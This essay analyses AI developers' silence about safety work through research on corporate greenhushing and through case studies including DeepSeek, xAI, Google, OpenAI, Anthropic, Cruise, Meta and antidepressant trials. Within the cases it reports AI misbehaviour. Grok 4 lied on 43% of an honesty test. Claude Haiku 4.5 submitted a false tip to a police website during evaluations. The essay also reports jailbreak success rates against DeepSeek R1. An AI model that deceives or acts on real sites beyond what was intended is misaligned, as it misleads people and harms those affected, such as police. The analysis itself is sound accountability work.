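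Delay is the most visibly expensive signal. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product, and CSET's researchers treated this as a costly signal of restraint. Delay is a weaker signal than outside access because a careless developer would lose about as much revenue from it, and because outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is waiting for safety reasons or because its product isn't ready. It still carries some information, since a developer that plans to use the time to fix problems gains more from waiting than a careless one does.

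CSET lists public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands. But a commitment binds a developer only if someone notices when the developer weakens it. Zhu found high rates of silent revision, which suggests that many of these commitments bind developers less than they appear to. The White House accord is also weakly binding because it is voluntary.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, adds that a signal requiring large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success. If only developers that accept falling behind can send the most convincing signals, few will be sent. The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly predicts that AI companies' voluntary information-sharing with government will probably become insufficient as transparency becomes more burdensome. Rosenstock also notes that one signal can mean different things to different receivers.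 Giving outsiders deep access, for example, may reassure customers but worry officials concerned about theft.

### Where the comparison with green products fails

The buyer in Hilton's game wants a green product enough to pay for it. AI customers want a model that doesn't leak data or give bad advice, but they have little personal reason to pay extra to lower the risk that a stranger will use it to build a weapon, because that harm would fall mostly on other people. Developers probably earn less from proving that they have reduced such risks than green companies earn from their labels, so even mild hostility could silence them on these subjects. CNAS (2026) suggests that governments, as customers, reward safe AI, which would add a buyer who cares about harm to others.

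A green claim is also good news by definition, whereas honest safety work often produces bad news. A system card may report that a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dishonestly. The developer that looked hardest for problems may publish the report that looks worst, and readers who can't judge how thorough the tests were may prefer the developer that found nothing. Environmental labels seldom have this problem, because a product's recycled content doesn't depend on how much effort goes into measuring it.

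In Hilton's game, the company knows for certain whether it is green, but AI developers are often unsure how dangerous their own models are, as Anthropic was about Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons. Lyon and Maxwell's model fits AI better on this point because its managers know only some of their results. It also suggests that a careful developer with incomplete evidence may be the most tempted to say nothing.

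AI safety does not yet have a certificate comparable to an established eco-label, with a common standard and a certifier that every buyer recognizes. Developers and evaluators negotiate access case by case, and some of the best evidence would help attackers if published. Until such a certificate exists, a careful developer that wants to prove its quality has to choose between publishing details that every hostile reader can use and sharing evidence privately, where most of the public can't see it.

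## What research on greenhushing found behind corporate silence

Theoretical models can explain why a careful company might keep quiet, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers need a record of companies' work that doesn't come from their publicity. Such records are rare, and the most quoted figures on greenhushing come from surveys in which companies described themselves.

### Studies that could check the work

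The most direct evidence comes from small hotels and holiday cottages in the Peak District, a national park in England. Font and colleagues studied the 31 accommodation businesses that held the park's Environmental Quality Mark in 2014. To earn the mark, owners described their environmental and social practices, an auditor visited to check them, and an independent panel decided. The audits contained 1,389 statements about what the businesses did, and only 407, just under 30%, also appeared on the businesses' websites.

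Five-star businesses published 40% of their sustainability actions, four-star businesses 27% and three-star businesses 12%. Some owners worked hard to offer car-free holidays, with electric bikes and a food store on site, but never mentioned carbon emissions. Only one of the 31 websites referred to climate change. In eight interviews, owners and managers gave mostly commercial reasons for saying so little. They thought guests didn't want to feel guilty on holiday, and that many guests believed environmentally friendly cleaning products worked less well. One said that a lot of talk about sustainability "might put guests off".

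Ordinary editing explains some of the gap, since the average audit had 45 statements and few hotels would want them all on a website. But the businesses favoured easy, vaguely worded actions for their websites and tended to leave harder facts, such as the results of a biodiversity survey, in the audits. These businesses were unusually committed, having stayed in the scheme and paid for their own certification after the park stopped subsidising it. Font and colleagues checked only websites, and owners may have told guests more in person.

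Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied much larger companies, the members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which is meant to identify leaders in sustainability. They searched the companies' sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory filings for mentions of their membership. Only 15% of members publicised it in 1999, when the index began, but 78% did by 2014, according to their summary in LSE Business Review. Carlos and Lewis think the share rose because the index became better known. Much of the early silence may therefore have had nothing to do with fear, because publicising membership would have impressed few people.

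Companies that later stayed quiet had often had a recent environmental problem, such as an oil spill or a lawsuit. The chip maker Advanced Micro Devices belonged to the index for 14 consecutive years and reported its membership every year except for a two-year period when it faced a lawsuit over building a campus in an environmentally sensitive area. Carlos and Lewis found that companies were less likely to publicise membership when the problem directly contradicted what membership implied. The effect was stronger for companies with a good environmental reputation, and when audiences understood and valued the index. These companies had more to lose from being accused of hypocrisy.

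These companies really did hold the membership they kept quiet about, but they were also in real trouble, so someone who treated a sudden silence as a warning sign would often have been right.

Both studies measured how many companies already known to be doing good work were silent. An outsider facing a silent company needs the reverse, the share of silent companies that are doing good work, which depends on how common poor performers are. In a group of 100 companies that deserve a place in the index and 100 that don't, 22 of the deserving ones might keep quiet, as in 2014, along with 90 of the others. Only 22 of the 112 silent companies, or 20%, would then be hiding good work. With only 20 undeserving companies, 18 of them silent, the share would rise to 55%. Apart from the 22%, these figures are invented, because neither study measured companies without the certificate.

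### Evidence from large samples

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* models disclosure as an inverted U, rising and then falling as companies do more sustainability work. It tests this model on 1,512 listed companies from 2003 to 2022, using data from the financial information company LSEG. Each company gets a score from 0 to 1 for internal action, based on 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has a sustainability committee. It gets another for external action, based on 24 questions, such as whether it reports its efforts to cut greenhouse gases.

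The inverted U depends on the statistical method. When the researchers sorted companies into ten bands by internal score, disclosure kept rising up to the top band, though more slowly. It fell in the upper bands only when they also controlled for how much each company had disclosed the year before. When they fitted a curve instead, disclosure always fell beyond a certain score, but that turning point ranged from about 0.45 to 0.80, depending on the controls. The median internal score was 0.42, so nearly half the observations could lie in the greenhushing range if the turning point is 0.45, but probably only a small minority do if it is 0.80.

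Part of the downturn may occur simply because a company that already does most of the 24 external actions has little room to add more. LSEG also draws largely on public information, so a company that hid its work completely would score low on both kinds of action and look like a poor performer. The inverted U is therefore suggestive evidence that some companies conceal good work, but it doesn't measure how many do.

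The paper also seems to conflict with Carlos and Lewis's finding that trouble made companies quieter. Companies with no recorded controversies disclosed about 2.6 points less on a 100-point scale than companies with many, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. Controversy may also push a company to report more overall while making it reluctant to boast about an award.

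More recently, Khrystyna Bochkay, Thorsten Sellhorn and Katharina Weiß examined how a large sample of American companies' annual reports to the securities regulator changed as political pressure rose in the United States. Bochkay summarized the results for ECGI, a corporate governance institute. Before 2024, almost no company mentioned hostility to ESG (environmental, social and governance policies) as a business risk. In 2024, many began to, and companies sharply cut their use of terms such as "ESG", "net zero" and "DEI". They wrote more about "talent development", "energy transition" and "supply-chain resilience", often to discuss much the same subjects.

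Formal use of the SASB standards, a common framework for sustainability reporting, fell among American companies after 2023 but kept growing elsewhere. American politics is therefore a much more convincing explanation for the decline than a worldwide loss of interest.

By 2025 the reports had changed in vocabulary, and they also contained less detail on sustainability and less about what companies were doing. Outsiders would have lost little from a change in vocabulary alone. Bochkay and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether this is "ESG camouflage", in which a company drops the label but keeps the information, or a wider retreat from reporting.

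How much companies say about sustainability also depends on the type of document. In *ESG Shifting Tides*, Viney, McCarthy and Drazan Chapman counted the word "sustainability" in two kinds of filing by large American companies. In proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before votes, the count fell in 2025 for the first time since at least 2010, but stayed above its 2023 level. Among 50 companies that had filed by early 2026, it had dropped below its 2022 level. But in the risk sections of annual reports, the count kept rising through 2025. Viney and colleagues point out that a company that deletes a known risk may face lawsuits if investors later lose money.

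Word counts can mislead in either direction. The retailer Target used "ESG" 62 times in its 2023 proxy statement and not at all in 2025. Mentions of "sustainability" fell only from 70 to 65, but most of those that remained were the name of a board committee. Target had cut its section on sustainability to three sentences and a link to its website.

Unlike the research above, *Navigating Anti-ESG Currents* measures what companies did about pollution. It compares their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions as American states passed anti-ESG laws at different times between 2021 and 2023. Its hypothesis is that companies may let greenhouse gas emissions rise, because the harm is slow and spread out, but keep controlling toxic emissions, which do immediate damage that could ruin a reputation. Testing this requires data on emissions rather than on what companies publish.

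### What companies told surveys

The climate consultancy South Pole did the most to popularize greenhushing as an idea. In 2022 it surveyed 1,200 large companies with net-zero targets (commitments to cut greenhouse gas emissions and balance out the rest). Insurance Journal (2022) reported that 23% of them did not plan to publicize their science-based targets, which set cuts in line with climate science. In the next edition, *Destination Zero*, Kähkönen, Hagbrink and colleagues (2024) found that the share was 18% in a new sample of 1,400 companies, but wrote that greenhushing had become "the new normal".

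Two other widely repeated figures from that edition are that 58% of companies were reducing their climate communications and that 70% were greenhushing. Grist reported the 70% as a share of sustainability-minded companies around the world, but neither figure describes the whole sample. *Destination Zero* gives the 58% as a share of the companies that found communicating harder than before, which were 44% of the sample. South Pole's press release, *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024), also includes companies that found it as hard as before in the base for that figure. One passage in the full report reads as if the base were every company surveyed.

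| What the 58% is a share of | Companies in that group | Companies saying less | Share of all 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that found communicating harder | 616 | 357 | 26% |
| Those that found it as hard or harder | 952 | 552 | 39% |
| All companies surveyed | 1,400 | 812 | 58% |

About a quarter is the safest estimate, because the first row fits the report's most explicit wording. *Destination Zero* applies the 70% figure to listed companies, and elsewhere to companies with net-zero dates of 2030 or earlier. But 70% of the 896 listed companies would be about 627, more than the 616 companies of all kinds that found communicating harder. So the 70% probably refers only to listed companies that had found communicating harder.

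South Pole has a commercial interest in the subject because it develops carbon projects and advises companies on climate plans. It probably gains when companies feel confident enough to advertise what they have bought. An outside firm, Sapio Research, collected the data, but nobody checked the answers against the companies' emissions or publications.

Some answers were hard to believe. In a 2023 survey, 37% of companies with net-zero targets said they would reach them by 2024 or earlier, and 81% said they were on track. Kähkönen and colleagues doubted the early dates and suspected that companies were leaving out emissions from their supply chains. The claim that companies were quietly doing good work depends on the same respondents, so the survey is weaker evidence for that claim than for the finding that many companies found it harder to talk about climate.

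It also points to a different cause than the American filings do. Of the companies saying less, 57% blamed changing regulation or stricter industry requirements, and 43% said they lacked the data to support their claims. France and Sweden had the highest rates of greenhushing. In the United States, 60% of companies were saying more.

By 2025, the American mood had changed. *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (Trellis, 2025) quotes a communications employee at a company with a large electric fleet who refused an interview request, explaining, "We don't want a target on our backs." The article also describes a September 2025 survey of 75 firms by a Harvard researcher and an independent consultant, which found that 85% had maintained or expanded their sustainability programmes but only 16% had publicly reaffirmed them. Beauchamp, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, cites what appears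 to be the same study and adds that 13% had retreated.

Of the 75 firms, about 64 had kept or expanded their programmes, and about 12 had said so. If those 12 were all among the 64, then roughly 52 of the 63 quiet firms, or 83%, had also kept or expanded theirs. That is close to the 85% among all the firms, so an outsider could infer almost nothing from a firm's silence about whether it had retreated.

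The 83% figure comes closest in this research to measuring how often silence hid real work, but it is weak evidence. The sample is small and consists of major brands. A firm that never publicly reaffirmed its programme may not have said less than before. If the firms described their own programmes, as Trellis's account suggests, they had an obvious reason to say they had cut nothing.

In 2025, EcoVadis, which sells sustainability ratings, ran a larger survey of 400 executives at American companies. According to ESG Dive, 31% said their company was investing more in sustainability but promoting it less, and 8% said it was still investing but not talking about it publicly. The survey has the same weakness as South Pole's, because EcoVadis also has customers who pay for sustainability work and benefits from the impression that such work continues.

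### NewClimate Institute's objection

NewClimate Institute doubts that greenhushing is a trend. Its *Greenhushing an emerging trend or sign of less greenwashing* reports that the institute's detailed reviews of more than 70 corporate climate strategies since 2022 found no sign of it. Several large companies, including Nestlé, Danone, Nike and Volvo Group, had instead stopped making carbon neutrality claims they couldn't support. Danone dropped such claims for brands like Evian but also promised to cut methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030. The institute traces much of the press coverage of greenhushing to South Pole's surveys and criticizes South Pole for not checking companies' answers.

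The disagreement is partly about definitions. NewClimate Institute counts a company as greenhushing only if it backslides from transparent, well-supported communication, while South Pole counts any company that deliberately says less. A company that withdraws a misleading slogan is therefore greenhushing under South Pole's definition, but the institute would consider it more honest. South Pole's results partly support the institute's view, since many of the quiet companies said they lacked data to back their claims.

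But reviews of published strategies can't show what companies never published. An auditor who had read only the Peak District businesses' websites would have missed most of their sustainability work too. The institute also used a narrow sample and wrote not long after March 2024, before the political attacks of 2025. It makes a good case that some silence reflects an end to greenwashing, but it can't rule out greenhushing. Font and colleagues' audits are much better evidence of greenhushing, at least among small businesses, and they show that it happens.

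### Whether silence became retreat

Most measures of companies' targets held up in 2025. Net Zero Tracker (2025) found that the number of American companies with net-zero targets had risen 9% in a year. One Stop ESG's *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets* (2026) reports that 82% of the companies that disclose climate information held or accelerated their targets in 2025, according to the accounting firm PwC. PwC's earlier analysis of more than 4,000 companies, described in Project Drawdown's *Corporate sustainability isn't backing down*, found that 16% were pulling back. By these figures, the retreat was small and hardly grew. But companies may not meet their targets, and PwC covered only companies that still disclosed, so its results would miss any that went completely silent and then cut their programmes.

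In the first half of 2025, 52% fewer companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, issued sustainability reports than a year earlier, according to Fenwick's *Sustainability Reporting is Down in 2025* (2025). Much of the drop came from companies delaying their reports while they waited to see what new European and Californian rules would require. The *2026 State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure Report* (2026), which covers reports S&P 500 companies published in 2025, found a much smaller fall of 6.8 percentage points.

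Silence could lead companies to do less sustainability work even if no one plans it. Alison Taylor, a business school professor, told Trellis that it is very hard to build momentum inside a company without setting and communicating an ambition. No study described here has followed a group of newly silent companies for several years and measured their performance independently, so the loss of detail that Bochkay and colleagues found in 2025 is an early warning but doesn't prove that companies had cut the work.

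### What applies to AI developers

The percentages can't be applied to AI developers. Even with audits and emissions data, environmental researchers disagree about how much good work goes unreported, and AI safety has few such records. There are also too few leading developers for an average to be much of a guide to any one of them. If developers said in a survey that they were quietly doing more safety work, their answers would deserve at least as much doubt as the answers to South Pole's survey.

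American companies dropped the contested words first and cut detail later. If an AI developer stops using the word "safety", a reader should therefore look for the same tests under names like "security" or "reliability" and compare how much detail remains. Target's proxy statements show why counting words isn't enough. Documents with legal consequences are also worth checking, because companies kept discussing sustainability in their risk disclosures while saying less about it elsewhere.

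Carlos and Lewis's findings suggest looking for recent trouble that contradicts the claim a company isn't making. If a developer stops publicising its child-safety work soon after a lawsuit over harm to children, the work may be real and the developer may fear looking hypocritical. The lawsuit may also be justified. Readers can't tell from the silence alone, but they can ask for evidence about the developer's child-safety work.

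The argument about anti-ESG laws suggests that AI developers under pressure to economize might be most likely to neglect research on loss of control, since any harm would come later and might be hard to trace to one company. They have strong reasons to keep filters that stop embarrassing or illegal outputs, because people quickly notice when those filters fail. If the argument holds for AI, outsiders should worry more about silence on long-term risks than about silence on everyday misuse.

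NewClimate Institute's point also applies to safety frameworks. A developer that deletes a promise it was never keeping publishes less, but it also stops misleading people. To distinguish this from a loss of useful information, a reader can check whether the developer ever gave evidence for the deleted claim and whether it replaced the claim with something more specific, as Danone did.

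## Cases in which silence hid safety work, or the lack of it

A few individual cases show what a company's silence hid, because the company eventually published or someone else found out. Surveys and large samples can't show this. The AI cases involve DeepSeek, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the others come from self-driving cars, social media and medicine. The quality of the evidence varies. Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report, while the figures for OpenAI's computing pledge come from anonymous sources.

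### DeepSeek's safety report

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, along with a preprint on its training. R1 has open weights, and by September people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. On September 17, DeepSeek published a revised version of the paper in Nature, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). Its supplement contains a safety report of about ten pages.

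The company had done a lot of testing. It wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on 28 subjects ranging from drugs to family ethics. It also combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, instructions meant to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model, GPT-4o, graded the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
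|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

With jailbreaks, R1 without a filter gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as any other model in the comparison. This is somewhat unfair to R1, because the figures for the American models include the effect of any filters their developers had added. DeepSeek's own chat service also had a filter, which sent conversations containing certain keywords to another DeepSeek model that decided whether to retract the answer. With the filter on, the service refused 87% of the jailbreak questions.

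People who downloaded R1 and ran it themselves didn't get that filter. DeepSeek advises them to add one in its safety report, which came out eight months after the model.

Peer review seems to have prompted much of this disclosure. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments.

The report doesn't show how much of the work DeepSeek had finished when it released R1. DeepSeek took some of the scores on public benchmarks from a Stanford website in April 2025. Its comparisons also include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February, after R1. DeepSeek may have tested R1 on its own questions earlier, but it gives no dates. The eight months of silence hid safety work, at least part of which came after the release.

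The tests also covered a limited range of dangers. Most measured whether R1 would give offensive, illegal or otherwise harmful answers, not how much it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it might evade human control. A later critique, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, lists "limited safety evaluations" among the risks that the Nature paper overlooked.

DeepSeek may have done more safety work than it has made public. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. They could not establish what the evaluation covered or when it took place, and DeepSeek did not comment. This is not enough evidence to confirm a case of hidden work.

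Because DeepSeek's model was open, outsiders could test it themselves without waiting for the company. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested R1 and two later DeepSeek models, and NIST reports that the center found security shortcomings that could put developers and consumers at risk.

### The testing behind Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quoted two researchers who disagreed about what that meant. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

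xAI published the answers six weeks after the release, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20. They suggest that Marks was right to ask about safeguards. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 answered 60% or 71% of questions correctly, depending on the version, while human experts had scored 22%. It also beat experts at finding errors in biological protocols. xAI named biology as the area of highest concern and said it had installed filters to block substantial help with critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. Unnamed outside testers found the model weaker than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack.

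Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions in a test of honesty under pressure, narrowly meeting the 50% limit in xAI's safety framework. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes Grok 4's model card as xAI's first and objects that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

The card is good evidence that xAI had tested Grok 4 by August, but weaker evidence about July. xAI gives no dates for the tests and says it evaluated the versions "now available to our customers", which differed from the original release. Soon after that release, xAI found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, and changed the model's standing instructions to stop this. xAI also says in the card that such instructions greatly reduce harmful answers and lying. The August scores for refusals and honesty may therefore be better than the version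 people used in July would have received.

The biology scores are less likely to have changed, because xAI removed the safeguards before measuring dangerous abilities. Marks's question about safeguards is still only partly answered, because xAI doesn't say whether the biology filters were in place on July 9.

Microsoft sells access to Grok 4 and tells customers that its own tests found the model less aligned than others it offers directly, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

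Together, Hendrycks's statement and the card make it likely that xAI tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it. But neither shows that the company had finished those tests or acted on the results by then.

### Outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Part of the dispute over Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was whether anyone outside the company had tested the model before its release on March 25, 2025. At the AI Seoul Summit a year earlier, Google had agreed to test models before deploying them, with input from "independent third-party evaluators" as appropriate. The phrase "as appropriate" let Google decide when outside testing was needed.

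Google's first answers were general. A spokesperson told Fortune in April that the model had undergone "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before its release. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the company did not answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Google later updated the model card to mention "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

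In their August open letter to Google, the sixty British lawmakers cited the company's promise of "public transparency" about its testing (PauseAI, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), they also objected that Google would not confirm whether government agencies such as the institute had taken part. Google DeepMind then told Fortune that the institute and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5. It described these checks as part of its development process, so a reader could easily have assumed that the institute had tested the model before its release.

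In a fuller answer to TIME, the company said it had shared the model with the institute, but only after March 25. It also named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

Outsiders therefore waited five months to learn that the British government's testers did not have access to the model before its public release. The other three may have tested it earlier, so this case confirms only a gap in government testing, not a complete absence of outside testing. It also doesn't suggest that Google's internal tests were poor.

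### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The promise was unusually concrete, but outsiders had no figures to check it against.

On May 17, 2024, the team's co-leader Jan Leike resigned and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Four days later, Fortune (2024) published an investigation based on accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using that share. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. The public learned of the shortfall about ten months after the pledge.

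The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

OpenAI had never made clear how it would count the 20%. One of Fortune's sources, whom Quartz also quoted, said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Even 5% is well above the New Yorker's estimate, if the estimate refers to the same total. OpenAI has since said it is keeping the commitment, which it described as covering safety work across the whole company.

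This is the least certain of the AI cases. Leike made the general complaint under his own name, but the figures come from unnamed people. No court file or company document confirms them, though the accounts agree with each other. If OpenAI wanted to rebut them, it could publish how much computing power the team received each quarter, which would reveal little of use to an attacker.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

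In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the incident publicly on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that Anthropic had not intended. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

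The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune reported that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Until the police heard about the incident, they could not discount the tip or look for others like it. If an officer had taken it seriously, detectives might have spent those two months on an invented lead. A detailed account in a system card half a year later would have helped researchers but not the detectives. The date of the warning can matter more to the people an incident affects than how much the developer eventually publishes.

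For part of the delay, Anthropic had not yet noticed the problem and so had nothing to report. Better monitoring might have helped then, but faster publication would not have.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. As Local News Matters (2024) recounts, the Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

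Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Cruise described the collision in its report but left out the second movement and the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The company had a lot to lose, because California had only recently allowed it to carry paying passengers without a driver.

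Official investigations revealed what had happened. California revoked Cruise's permit, and the company temporarily stopped all operations. By late January 2024 the dragging was public knowledge, and Liedtke (2024) reported that the Justice Department was investigating. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million that September for not fully reporting the crash.

In November, 13 months after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* gives the charge as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The agreement defers prosecution as long as Cruise cooperates and files annual reports. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* notes that officials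 credited Cruise for its prompt internal investigation after the false report.

Cruise's false report went to the regulator and left out the most important fact. This matters for judging AI developers, because one that publishes little may say that it tells the regulator everything. Confidential reporting can replace publication only if the regulator has some way to check what it receives.

### Meta's study with Nielsen

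In 2020, Meta's researchers ran a study called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Meta did not publish the results. They became public in November 2025 because American school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies had obtained internal documents through the court.

People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to those documents, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. A Meta employee privately insisted that the study did show a causal effect, according to the filings, Shepparton News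 reports.

These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and Meta disputes them. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* includes the company's reply that the study's method was flawed. The objection has some merit because participants knew they had stopped using Facebook, and anyone who had read that it was bad for them might have expected to feel better. But Meta could have published the study with that caveat, and other researchers could have tried a better design.

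According to the school districts, Meta also lost its own chance to find out, since a second study could have settled any doubts it had about the method. An unfavourable result that a company keeps private can also lead it to stop the research, and the company's silence then hides the lack of further work as well as the result.

### Antidepressant trials

The most complete measurement of what silence hides comes from medicine. Drug companies seeking to sell a medicine in the United States submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers judge the results, but doctors mostly read medical journals. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients and looked for each trial in the published literature.

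They found 74 trials. Drug Store News' *NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published* gives the main counts, which work out as follows:

| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked favourable. The FDA's files contained 74 trials, only 38 of which (51%) were positive.

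The table also shows what share of the silences hid something bad, which research on greenhushing couldn't establish. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 (about 96%) had negative or questionable results, compared with 49% of all the trials. That is close to what the simplest disclosure models predict. Doctors who knew that a trial had taken place but couldn't find it in a journal would usually have been right to assume that it had gone badly.

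Turner and colleagues used their own judgement to decide what counted as "published as if positive". The counts also don't show who was responsible for each missing paper, since journals may reject negative results and researchers may not bother to write them up.

The full evidence took years to come to light, although the government had held it all along. Turner and colleagues found it by matching the regulator's reviews with journal articles, without needing a leak or lawsuit. A similar study of AI would need a complete list of the tests developers had run, including those they never mentioned in public.

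### What revealed the truth

| Case | What outsiders didn't know | Who brought it out | Time taken | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Weak resistance to jailbreaks without a filter | Peer reviewers | 8 months | Company's report |
| Grok 4 | Expert-level biology scores | xAI, after public criticism | 6 weeks | Company's card |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No British government test before release | Lawmakers and journalists | 5 months | Company's statements |
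| OpenAI pledge | Far less computing power than promised | Current or former insiders | About 10 months | Anonymous sources |
| Claude's false tip | A model had sent it | Anthropic | 2 months | Company's report |
| Cruise | The car had dragged the victim | Regulators and prosecutors | Under 4 months; 13 to an admission | Company's admission |
| Meta | A study had linked Facebook to harm | Opponents in a lawsuit | 5 years | Disputed court filings |
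| Antidepressants | Most unfavourable trials | Independent researchers | Years | Regulator's files |

A missing safety report was a poor guide to whether safety work had been done. xAI and Google each released a model without a report, and each said it had tested the model. They differed in how they answered specific questions. Hendrycks named a type of test, and xAI later published results of that type. When reporters asked Google whether a particular institute had taken part, the company gave a general assurance, but it turned out that the institute had not taken part before release. Two cases can't establish a rule, and companies have other reasons for not answering reporters, but a general reply to a yes-or-no question is a reason to keep asking.

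OpenAI's pledge gave a clear number but was hard to check, because OpenAI did not make clear how it would count toward that number and published no running total. If a developer promises a share of its resources to safety, outsiders should ask at the start what total the share is taken from, over what period the developer will measure it, and when the developer will report.

The first thing to look for in a late report is the dates of the tests. Neither DeepSeek nor xAI gave the dates of its own tests, and both could have done much of the work after people noticed it was missing. When there are no dates, comparisons with other models can help, because a report that compares a model with a rival released later must include at least some testing done after the rival's release.

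The cases also suggest that outsiders need to know what a developer's safety tests found, as well as whether it ran any. DeepSeek, xAI, Meta and the drug companies had all done real tests and left unwelcome results unpublished. Even when outsiders are right to believe that a silent developer is doing safety work, or a developer assures them that it tested a model, they shouldn't assume that the tests found the product safe.

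Nobody learned the whole truth from what the companies had already published. The people who got the fullest answers had some power over the company. Courts could demand Meta's documents, prosecutors could charge Cruise, and the FDA could refuse to approve a drug without trial results. Nature's reviewers had less power, but DeepSeek wanted its paper in the journal. Reporters and lawmakers could only embarrass Google, which answered them piecemeal.

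Power did not always make disclosure faster. The Meta study took five years to come out, while xAI published its model card after six weeks of criticism. The criticism may not have prompted xAI to publish, because European transparency rules for AI models also took effect that August.

Insiders were essential in the OpenAI case because no test of a released model could have revealed how the company divided its chips. They also faced the most personal risk, so whistleblower law matters for facts of this kind.

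### The cases nobody has found

Known cases are a biased sample because they include only silences that were later exposed. They show what silence can hide, but not how often it hides a lack of safety work.

Known cases may overstate how often silence hides gaps in safety work, because gaps produce accidents, lawsuits and resignations, while careful work that nobody publicised rarely makes the news. Suppose 100 AI developers are silent, 50 hiding good work and 50 hiding gaps. If outsiders eventually learn the truth about 2 of the first group and 10 of the second, gaps will look five times as common as good work, even though the two are equally common.

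The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A developer with good safety results can disclose them whenever that becomes useful, but one with a gap in its safety work has strong reason to stay quiet. If few gaps cause a visible accident, the known cases will make silent developers look better than they are. Only the antidepressant study largely avoids this problem, because Turner and colleagues started from the regulator's list of trials instead of from trials that had caused a scandal.

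The sample also leaves out recent secrets that will take years to emerge. The five AI cases each came out in under a year, but most date from 2025 or 2026, so they don't show that AI developers can't keep such things secret for long. If a developer buried a result like Meta's in 2025, it could take as long to emerge as Meta's study did, and the public might not hear of it until 2030.

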